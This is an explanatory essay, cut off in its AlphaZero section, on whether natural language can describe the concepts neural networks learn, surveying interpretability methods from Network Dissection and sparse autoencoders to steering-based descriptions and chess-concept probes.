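# Can natural language express the concepts neural networks learn?

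## What it means to express a network's concept in words

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random and are adjusted by a training procedure until the outputs are right. Engineers do not write the rules the network follows, so nobody chooses how it groups its inputs. Some of the groups match familiar categories, such as dogs or the colour red, but others may match nothing people have a word for.

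Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what these internal groupings are and what they do. It usually produces short descriptions, in ordinary language, of what parts of the network respond to, such as coffee or expressions of regret. These descriptions are convenient because people can read them, search them and argue about them. How much they capture depends a good deal on what "capture" means.

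### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network is made up of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. The list at one layer for a given input is called an activation. For example, a layer halfway through a language model might hold one list of 4,000 numbers when the model processes the word "espresso" and a different list when it processes "coffin". A neuron is one position in the list at a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. One neuron might stay near zero for most words but rise sharply for the names of cities.

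Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron stood for one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which a neuron fires only at, say, the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real networks looked messier. In the most famous example, a neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that this neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has to represent more features than it has neurons uses the same neurons for several unrelated features.

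Many researchers therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that seems to stand for one thing. In a space with, say, 4,000 axes, an activation is a point, and moving it in a direction can change many coordinates at once in fixed proportions. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recall the classic example from an early language model. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" works as a direction in that model.

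A researcher who already knows which property to look for can use a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to detect that property in an activation. A probe for French text multiplies each of the activation's 4,000 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and classifies the text as French if the total passes a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require choosing a property in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features in a large learned list. Ronge and colleagues used SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open language model, with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. One feature in layer 18 responds to "coffee" and "espresso" in English and to coffee-related words in German and Japanese.

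In 2026, researchers disputed whether interpretability needs this second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that as few neurons as SAE features account for a given behaviour. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the apparent tangle in early image networks to flawed architectures and weak tools, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons "concisely describable". But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if every neuron had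 a perfect one-line description, describing a single step in a large model would take a great many lines.

### When a pattern counts as a concept

Here, a concept is a way of grouping inputs or situations that a person or network uses in further judgement or action. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks what they do. People use concepts to sort things, for example by classing the Munich and London metros as metros but not a bus. Concepts also enable people to do things. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately hard sums that she has never met before. She may have it only in part and make mistakes with negative numbers.

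Applied to networks, this means that a part of a network represents a concept if it activates when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben again uses addition as the example. The part should be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network should fail at sums it could do before.

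Many appealing findings meet only the first condition, that a pattern is active when a human category is present. In one image network, researchers linked up to 37 separate units to "airplane". Their standard was loose, requiring only a 4% overlap between the image region where a unit was active and the region people had labelled. When researchers later removed units from networks, performance on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers, but did not measure, that deleting all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to the network's ability to detect airplanes. A defender of the units could reply that a network may hold the same concept in several places and lose little until all of them are gone. Even so, the burden of proof seems to fall rightly on anyone who names a pattern after a human category, since being active alongside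 the category is not enough to justify the name.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding also requires that a representation be able to be wrong. If a researcher copies the activity that represents a property from an input that has the property into the network's processing of one that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt this condition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

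By these tests, networks appear to learn both human and non-human concepts. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time. A texture typical of sweaters may predict very well whether a picture shows a sweater, although people do not use it to recognize one. Freiesleben speculates that the concepts useful for pure prediction probably include many more that humans do not use than ones they do.

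### Why examples do not settle the word

Even if a pattern does play the role of a concept in the computation, someone still has to find out which concept it is. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) sees this as a problem much older than neural networks. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have distinguished a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. The methods Räz reviews all identify concepts through instances, which are only a small part of the extension, and many different meanings fit the same instances.

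A unit that responds to every photograph of a plane may be detecting planes, or it may be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars. This ambiguity is a version of W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Freiesleben gives a more everyday example in which basketballs are the only orange things in a set of example pictures, so a researcher looking for the direction for "basketball" may find the one for "orange" instead. Methods that choose the best label from a fixed list may also choose a wrong one because the right label isn't on the list, a problem Räz takes from Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument.

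Testing with concept activation vectors, a method from 2018, helps with the fixed list by letting researchers supply their own examples. The user collects examples of a concept and random counterexamples, fits a linear classifier to the network's activations, and takes the direction that separates the two groups. The method can find only concepts that a linear classifier can detect. More seriously for this question, nobody can collect examples of a concept that nobody has, so the method cannot reveal the non-human concepts a network relies on.

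Räz suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses, and testing them on artificial data in which the intermediate concepts (paws, fur, horns) are labelled as well as the animals. Agreement between independent methods should raise confidence, but only as far as the methods themselves are reliable. Describing concepts one at a time may also miss how they depend on each other. When one language has more colour words than another, the boundaries between colours differ across the whole palette. Räz thinks that concepts competing for limited room inside a network may be interdependent in the same way. If the analogy holds, a label for one feature is incomplete without an account of its neighbours, though Räz admits that methods for studying whole sets of concepts are scarce.

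### Recognition, reconstruction and use

A description of a feature can meet three different standards. It meets the standard of recognition if a reader can tell from it when the feature is active, and the standard of reconstruction if a reader can rebuild the activation from it. It meets the standard of use if a reader can do with the concept what the network does with it, or at least predict what the network will do.

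A description of the inputs that activate a feature may not tell a reader how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. A reader with that description would pick out the right sentences, but would not know that amplifying the feature pushes the model towards the idea of war. The reader needs both facts to see that the feature promotes talk of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

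The same researchers turned this into two tests and ran them on some 12,000 features from four language models. For the input test, another model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes this lenient test if the first five produce a higher average activation than the other five. For the output test, the model under study writes text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified instead, and a judge model picks the text that fits the description. Descriptions written from activating examples, the standard practice, did better on the input test and worse on the output test than descriptions written from a feature's effects on output. The gaps were often large, up to 15% to 30%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

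A description of when a single neuron fires can also miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 that adds the word "John" in two unrelated settings, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. Ronge and colleagues found three features in different layers that had the same description, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of a coffee text and changed the model's writing in different ways. One of them also fired on "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead. This feature seems to track the letters "coff", so its description does not fully capture even when it fires. *FADE* (2025), a framework for scoring descriptions,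 reports that measures of when a feature fires and of what it does often correlate, but a good score on the first does not establish a causal role.

Reconstruction requires much more detail than either of the other standards. The description "references to coffee" leaves out how strongly the feature is active and everything else the activation holds at that moment. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers began to test this standard directly by having one model write a text and another rebuild the activation from it. Passing this test would not guarantee understanding, because someone could restore all 4,000 numbers in the activation correctly without knowing what they are for.

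### Four claims about what words cannot do

People who say that language cannot express what a network has learned may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who say that a network's concept can't be expressed in words may mean that there is no single word for it. This is common and rarely a serious problem. English has no one word for "war as a figure of speech for commercial rivalry", but that phrase expresses the concept. People can also coin new words, as some researchers propose to do for machine concepts. In Freiesleben's example, nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and now children learn it.

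A stronger claim is that no combination of existing words describes the concept briefly. Whether this is true of a given concept depends on how much regularity there is in what it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. On their account, a good explanation restates many observations in fewer terms, and observations with no pattern cannot be shortened. If a feature fired on 10,000 unrelated phrases, its shortest description might be the list of those phrases. But a strange concept can still have a short description. Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* discusses Nelson Goodman's invented adjective "grue", which seems thoroughly unnatural but can be defined in one sentence: it applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then.

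A network might also have concepts that no description could convey to a person, however long the lesson. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that matter to the network's computation but cannot be translated into human terms. They distinguish these from machine concepts that people lack so far but might acquire with effort. They argue that interpretability research rests on the assumption that alien concepts are few or absent, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences; the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that either form is true, and they leave the definition of the class to later work.

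"Grue" is an odd word, but it is still a predicate, something one says of an object. Eklund's discussion suggests that a more deeply foreign language would need sentences built from something other than names and predicates, or contents without truth conditions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, to whom Eklund is responding, suggest that a language model's outputs might express constraints on probabilities rather than statements that are true or false. Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible, but allows that every example offered so far may turn out to have a familiar structure, and treats applying the idea to actual AI systems as speculation.

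Any finite network can be described completely in English, so the most sweeping claim, that no description exists, is false. A network consists of finitely many weights, each stored to finitely many digits, and a recipe for combining them. Someone could write all of this out in English words and read it aloud. Reading the weights of an 8-billion-weight model at one per second would take about 250 years. A listener who took perfect notes could then calculate every activation for every input with pencil and paper.

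Reciting a network's weights in words settles very little, because researchers already have the weights. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic writes, "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but says that we don't understand why the math results in the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell and still cannot explain the animal. They use David Marr's distinction between how a machine physically carries out a task, what procedure it follows, and what the task is. Reciting the weights gives the arithmetic completely, but the listener still has to work out the procedure and the purpose. It is therefore true but trivial that language can in principle express anything a network computes. The useful question is whether it can do so in descriptions short enough to use and clear enough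 to follow.

### How many words an activation would need

A rough count helps to locate the difficulty. The figures are an illustration and describe no particular model. Suppose that an activation consists of 4,000 numbers and that 8 bits suffice to store each one, which allows 256 different values. The activation then holds

4,000 × 8 = 32,000 bits.

Now take a text of 500 tokens, about a page, from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each choice of a token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so the page holds at most

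500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits,

roughly a quarter of what the activation contains. To hold all of it, the text would need 32,000 / 16.6 ≈ 1,930 tokens, or about four pages.

That figure is too favorable to language because it counts every possible string of tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If readable prose carried a tenth of the maximum information per token, the text would grow to about 19,300 tokens, which a person could still read in an hour or so. So capacity is a fairly small obstacle. But the four-page version would be a cipher. Each token would stand for about 16 binary digits, and a reader with the codebook could restore the activation perfectly and learn nothing from the text.

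We don't need all 32,000 bits either, because much of an activation makes little difference to what the network does. Tigges and colleagues tested this on a model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and set the rest to zero. According to inneratom-ai, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. If the later layers act on the topic of coffee, the words "about coffee" may be more useful than thousands of exact digits.

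Which details matter also depends on the reader's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A coarse description is enough for someone who wants to nudge a model towards talking about coffee, but someone who has to guarantee that the model will never do a certain thing may need exactly the details it leaves out.

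## Naming what image networks detect, 2017 to 2026

Researchers can use photographs to measure how well a word fits part of a network. People outline the lamp in a picture, for example, and a program checks whether that part of the network is active in the same place. From 2017, researchers used such outlines to name units in networks that classify images. They first used single words from a fixed list, and later logical formulas, free-form captions, and descriptions from models that handle both pictures and text.

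### A fixed list of words

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to name the individual units of image networks. A unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its output is a small map of where it is more or less active. To get the names, they merged several image collections into one with 1,197 labels, each an English word for an object, part, scene, material, texture or colour. People had outlined most of the objects and parts down to the pixel.

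The method takes the places where a unit is most active, the top 0.5% of positions across all the pictures, and compares them with the outlines for each label. The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

Suppose a picture consists of 100 squares. The unit is active on 12 of them, the outline of a dog covers 20, and 8 squares are in both regions. Together the regions cover 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 squares, so the score is 8/24, or about 0.33. In practice, the areas are summed over the whole collection. Each unit gets the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04, the 4% overlap mentioned earlier. Two regions of 13 squares each that share one square score 1/25, or exactly 0.04.

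Freiesleben objects that nobody justified this threshold and that even the best examples on display reach only about 0.3. The units that Bau and colleagues chose to show on their project page range from 0.058 to 0.293. These scores are low partly because a unit's active region always covers only 0.5% of the positions. If dogs filled 5% of the area, a unit that fired only on dogs could score at most 0.5/5 = 0.1.

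A unit can also detect an object well while outlining it poorly. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for "airplane". Its peak activation still separated pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A low IoU is therefore weak evidence for a name, but it does not show that the name is wrong.

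The share of units that can be named varies widely. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the network with the airplane unit, match 93 labels: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In the ResNet from the 2017 study, according to Freiesleben, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold for any label, and only about a quarter of the labels match any unit. Directions match labels more often than single units do. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports that 407 of 512 learned directions in a smaller ResNet pass the threshold, although it is still 0.04 and most of the 269 labels they match are scenes.

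Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the names. Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, raters accepted 71% of the names from the list and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and patterns, they accepted 37% and 82%.

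The gap was widest for textures. In the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), raters accepted 39% of the listed names for texture units in the last layer, against 96% of the human descriptions. There were only 23 such units, but the result suggests that people had words for what the units detected that were missing from the list. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a missing concept. But those percentages cover only the units that people could describe to the raters' satisfaction, which were 194 of the 256 in the last layer. For the other 62, raters accepted neither the listed name nor a human description.

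Another experiment shows that the number of nameable units is a poor measure of how much information a network has learned. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and later layers can undo it, but the number of distinct labels that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. When the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The same information can therefore look easy or hard to put into words, depending on whether researchers inspect the original units or the rotated ones.

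### Whether the named units do what their names suggest

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested what the units do by switching off the four that mattered most to VGG-16's recognition of ski resorts, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top 20 units off, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. Across all 365 kinds of scene, removing the 20 most important units for each kind reduced accuracy at recognizing it to an average of 53.0%.

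This effect is much larger than the 8% average loss in the earlier removal tests. But the researchers chose the 20 units based on their effect on accuracy, not their names, so the result mainly shows that the network relies on a few units to recognize each scene.

They did choose units by name in a second network, which generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees by 53.3% and left the buildings in place, with parts of walls that the trees had hidden now visible. The word "tree" predicted this effect, although almost half of the tree area remained. Switching on 20 door units added a door where there had been a window but almost never in the sky or on a tree, which a person who knew only the name "door" would not have predicted.

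### From single words to formulas

A single label describes a unit poorly if the unit responds to several things, or to only one kind of thing within a category. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore combined labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with the single labels that fit a unit best, extends each with another label, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats.

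One unit in their network had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula combining three labels raised the IoU to 0.12, and one combining ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-label formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, and excludes football fields. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, a concept English can express in two words, so "bullring" was a poor label for it.

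Over all 512 units in the layer, the average score rose 68%, from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Some increase was guaranteed because the search over formulas included every single label. The drop in shared descriptions is more informative, because it shows that single labels did not capture some differences between units. With one label each, 15 units were all described as "pool table", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to a single unit. With three labels, 97% of the descriptions were unique.

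Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination and that 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 divide as follows:

| What the formula looked like | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with related meanings | 50 | kinds of tower |
| Labels with no obvious relation, but a visible common pattern | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
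| One label with an exception | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

The cradle, the bus and the fire escape all have vertical rails. The list had no label for vertical rails, so the program could only name things that have them. A person who looked at the pictures supplied the missing phrase at once, so for these 28 units the gap was in the list rather than in English.

Formulas can also help predict a network's mistakes. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the label "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network changed its answer to "grotto", and so did several other networks trained on the same pictures.

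Even with an average overlap of 0.099, the formulas leave most of the units' activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest may come from noise, mistakes by the units or concepts missing from the list. The search may also have missed better formulas because it kept only ten candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

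A more basic problem is that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. Zhou and colleagues had already found one unit that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses. When they counted weaker activations as well, the best label for both was the colour brown. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides a unit's activations into ranges and finds a formula for each. The resulting description is fuller but several times as long.

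### Free captions

*CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating descriptions of neurons, points out that describing a unit with a formula still requires images in which someone has outlined every concept. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which instead writes a caption for each unit. Its captioning model learned from people's descriptions of the image regions where units were active.

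A caption such as "something brown" may be true of a unit's favourite regions and still be nearly useless, because it is true of so many others. MILAN therefore searches for a caption with a high value of

log p(caption | regions) − λ log p(caption).

The first term rewards a caption that is likely for these regions. The second penalises one that is likely for any regions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose, using invented figures, that "something brown" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "dog faces" has 0.04 and 0.001. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, "something brown" scores log 2 ≈ 0.7 and "dog faces" scores log 40 ≈ 3.7. The more specific caption scores higher even though it is less likely for these regions.

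MILAN's captioner can produce "vertical rails" even if nobody put that phrase on a list. Training on people's descriptions of the image regions that activate units also helps. According to the MILAN paper, an earlier method that used an ordinary image captioner on clusters of pictures missed the simpler visual patterns those pictures shared. But MILAN still depends on what people described. If a unit responds to something people do not notice, the captioner has no example descriptions of it and will probably describe something noticeable nearby instead.

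### Cues that people do not use

There is good evidence that image networks rely on cues people overlook. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied the tiny changes to a picture that can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon while people see no difference. They proposed that these changes alter cues that help predict the class but are easily disrupted. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f gives each picture x a value f(x). The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive even after the most damaging small change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the robustness test.

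To show that such features carry real information, the researchers altered each picture in a training set very slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class, so a picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

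With ten classes and new labels picked at random, the network was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class got the label of one specific other class, so anything visible in the pictures pointed to a wrong answer. The network was still right about 44% of the time. It could only have learned to recognize cats from the faint patterns that the alterations added, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

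A formula over pixel values can state these patterns exactly, but a reader who had the formula still could not see the pattern in a photograph. People seem to be limited more by their eyesight than by their vocabulary, much as they can talk about the ultraviolet markings on a flower but need a special camera to see them. No one knows whether the patterns also have a short description that would make sense to a person, and Freiesleben treats it as an open question whether people could understand them even in principle.

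Texture is a much milder case. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was about 22%, and it would typically label this cat an elephant.

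"It goes by the skin and ignores the outline" describes this tendency well. The cue is unfamiliar only as a way of recognizing cats, and the raters' approval of human descriptions of texture units also suggests that words can describe such cues. The tendency also depends on training. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on pictures repainted in the styles of different artworks, which made texture unreliable, it chose the shape about 81% of the time.

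Model metamers are the hardest case for putting what networks detect into words. In colour science, metamers are lights with different physical make-up that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made equivalent images for networks. They adjusted random noise until it produced matching activation to a natural picture at a chosen layer, and checked that the network put both pictures in the same class. They then asked people to sort the generated pictures into 16 categories.

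People recognized many of the metamers from early layers, but they did little better than guessing on those from late layers of most standard networks. These late-layer pictures often looked like noise. So the activation that a researcher might describe as "elephant" also arises from pictures that no one would call an elephant, and tests on natural photographs would never reveal this.

It is hard to see what a better word would be, since "every picture that produces this activation" is accurate but tells the reader nothing new. Other networks usually failed to recognize the metamers too, so the grouping is probably peculiar to one network rather than a real pattern that people have yet to name. Of these findings, this is the closest to something inexpressible, because nobody has a short description of the grouping and there is little reason to expect one. It isn't a fixed property of neural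 networks, though, because people recognized more of the metamers from networks trained partly on pictures with small changes designed to mislead them.

### Steering and concept banks in 2026

By 2026, models that accept both pictures and text could write the descriptions. The usual method is to show such a model the pictures that activate a feature most and ask what they have in common. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on the image-processing part of two such models. Instead of showing a model the pictures that activate a feature, they gave it a blank white picture, added the feature's direction to the activation at every position, and asked the model what it saw. Because the picture is empty, any content in the answer has to come from the added feature or from the model's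 guesswork.

To test a description, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how strongly the pictures activated the feature. For one of the models, Gemma 3, a picture drawn from a steering description activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph 67.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Descriptions based on the five most activating pictures reached 79.1% when a heat map marked where the feature was active. Combining the two methods by steering the model while it processed those five pictures raised the figure to 83.8%. Steering descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion weights.

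Steering did avoid the common error of naming an animal when the feature responds to the background. A feature for branches may be most active in photographs of birds, because birds sit on branches. The description of one such feature from example pictures was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. The researchers looked at the 300 features where the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In the second model, InternVL3, descriptions from heat-mapped examples named an animal instead of the background for 125 of them. The combined method still made this error for 117, so it had not solved the problem despite its better scores.

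Asking a model to explain its own classification is easier still, but it tests what the model can write, not what its activations contain. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify pictures and justify their answers in increasingly formal ways, up to statements in a formal logic. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the most formal kind. The drop is small, about 15 pictures in the roughly 400 trials for each kind, but it gives no reason to think that a stricter language makes explanation easier.

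Other recent methods again choose descriptions from a list, but a language model now writes the list. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) first finds the neurons that contributed most to a classification. It then generates an artificial picture that strongly activates these neurons and chooses the phrases from the list that best match the picture. For one photograph of a cat, this method gave "whisker spots", while an older method gave "cushions", which were in the photograph but irrelevant.

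The phrases come from a concept bank of 130 candidates for each picture. A language model given the predicted class writes 100 of them, and a model given both the class and the picture writes the other 30. Neither model has access to the classifier's internals. If the classifier had relied on one of the faint patterns from the relabelling experiment, no phrase in the bank would describe it, and the method would still return the nearest one. "Whisker spots" could be such an answer. This is Räz's "bad lot" problem again. A longer bank makes it less likely but cannot remove it, because the method cannot return "none of these".

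*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a bank of named concepts misses. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat, and a model that matches text to pictures estimates a map of where each phrase appears. The method keeps these maps fixed and learns one direction in the classifier's activations for each phrase, so that together the directions rebuild the activations as closely as possible. The researchers compared it with FACE, a method that chooses its own directions freely but doesn't name them.

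The named directions were slightly better at restoring the classifier's prediction when the researchers added them back one by one. But removing the unnamed directions disrupted the prediction more, scoring 0.939 against 0.902 on photographs of objects and 0.919 against 0.880 on scenes. The 25 phrases apparently missed some of what the classifier used. However, the methods differ in more than naming, since FACE also adjusts its directions to fit the classifier's output.

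The true gap could be larger than these scores suggest. The method learns the direction for "pointy ears" from whatever the classifier computes where ears appear, which may include fur texture or patterns too faint to see. The direction labeled "pointy ears" would then represent those features too.

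## Looking for human concepts in chess and Go networks, 2016 to 2024

Board games avoid some difficulties of working with photographs. The rules are exact, so a program can work out whether a king is in check without anyone outlining objects by hand. Players have spent centuries building a vocabulary for what matters on the board. The best programs also play far better than people, so if networks learn useful concepts that people lack, games are a likely place to find them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* adds that ratings measure the strength of both people and programs, which makes it easier to check whether a concept is useful in chess than in medicine or science.

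### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game startled the commentators. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that almost all of them said no human would play it, and that AlphaGo's engineers estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some observers thought the move must be a glitch. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game.

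The commentators could describe move 37 but couldn't explain why it was good. It resembled a shoulder hit, a common shape, but was farther from the edge than usual, as a participant in the online discussion *What was so great about move 37* points out. The same participant says the commentators first thought it was a misclick, then a move they didn't understand, then one known to be bad, and finally accepted it with surprise. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, mentions only "creative moves that surprised the expert commentators".

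Move 37 is weak evidence that a machine had an idea nobody could put into words, though people sometimes treat it as proof. The commentators were speaking live, and none of them had looked inside the network. AlphaGo also searched many possible continuations before it moved, so the reason for the move may have been spread over many specific sequences rather than contained in a single idea. To find out whether a program shares players' concepts, researchers have to look at its activations.

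### Turning a chess concept into a number

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could not have copied human concepts from human games. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. In the first version of the paper (2021), they argued that if strong networks' representations bore no resemblance to human concepts, people would have limited ability to understand even faithful explanations of the networks' decisions.

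AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an evaluation, between −1 and 1, of how the game is likely to end. A separate search procedure uses both to look ahead. The researchers studied only the network, whose main part has 20 blocks of layers.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, the function for "bishop pair" gives 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions give a range of values, such as the difference in the number of pawns. Many already existed in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). McGrath and colleagues added 116 functions of their own.

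Their positions came from 100,000 human games. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. For a concept with a range of values, training chooses the probe's weights w₁, w₂, … to minimise

squared error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the activation and is called sparse. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training the probe does not change the network.

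The score for a graded concept is r², the share of the variation that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8. They trained a new probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

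### What AlphaZero had learned, and when

Probes found many of the human concepts in the network. For most of them, probes scored poorly on the raw position and on the untrained network, so the high scores on the trained network reflected something it had learned to compute. In many cases, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. From that point in training, scores rose steeply across the first layers and levelled off by about the tenth.

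Some concepts did not follow this pattern. Accuracy at predicting whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that later layers still compute threats. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network during training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

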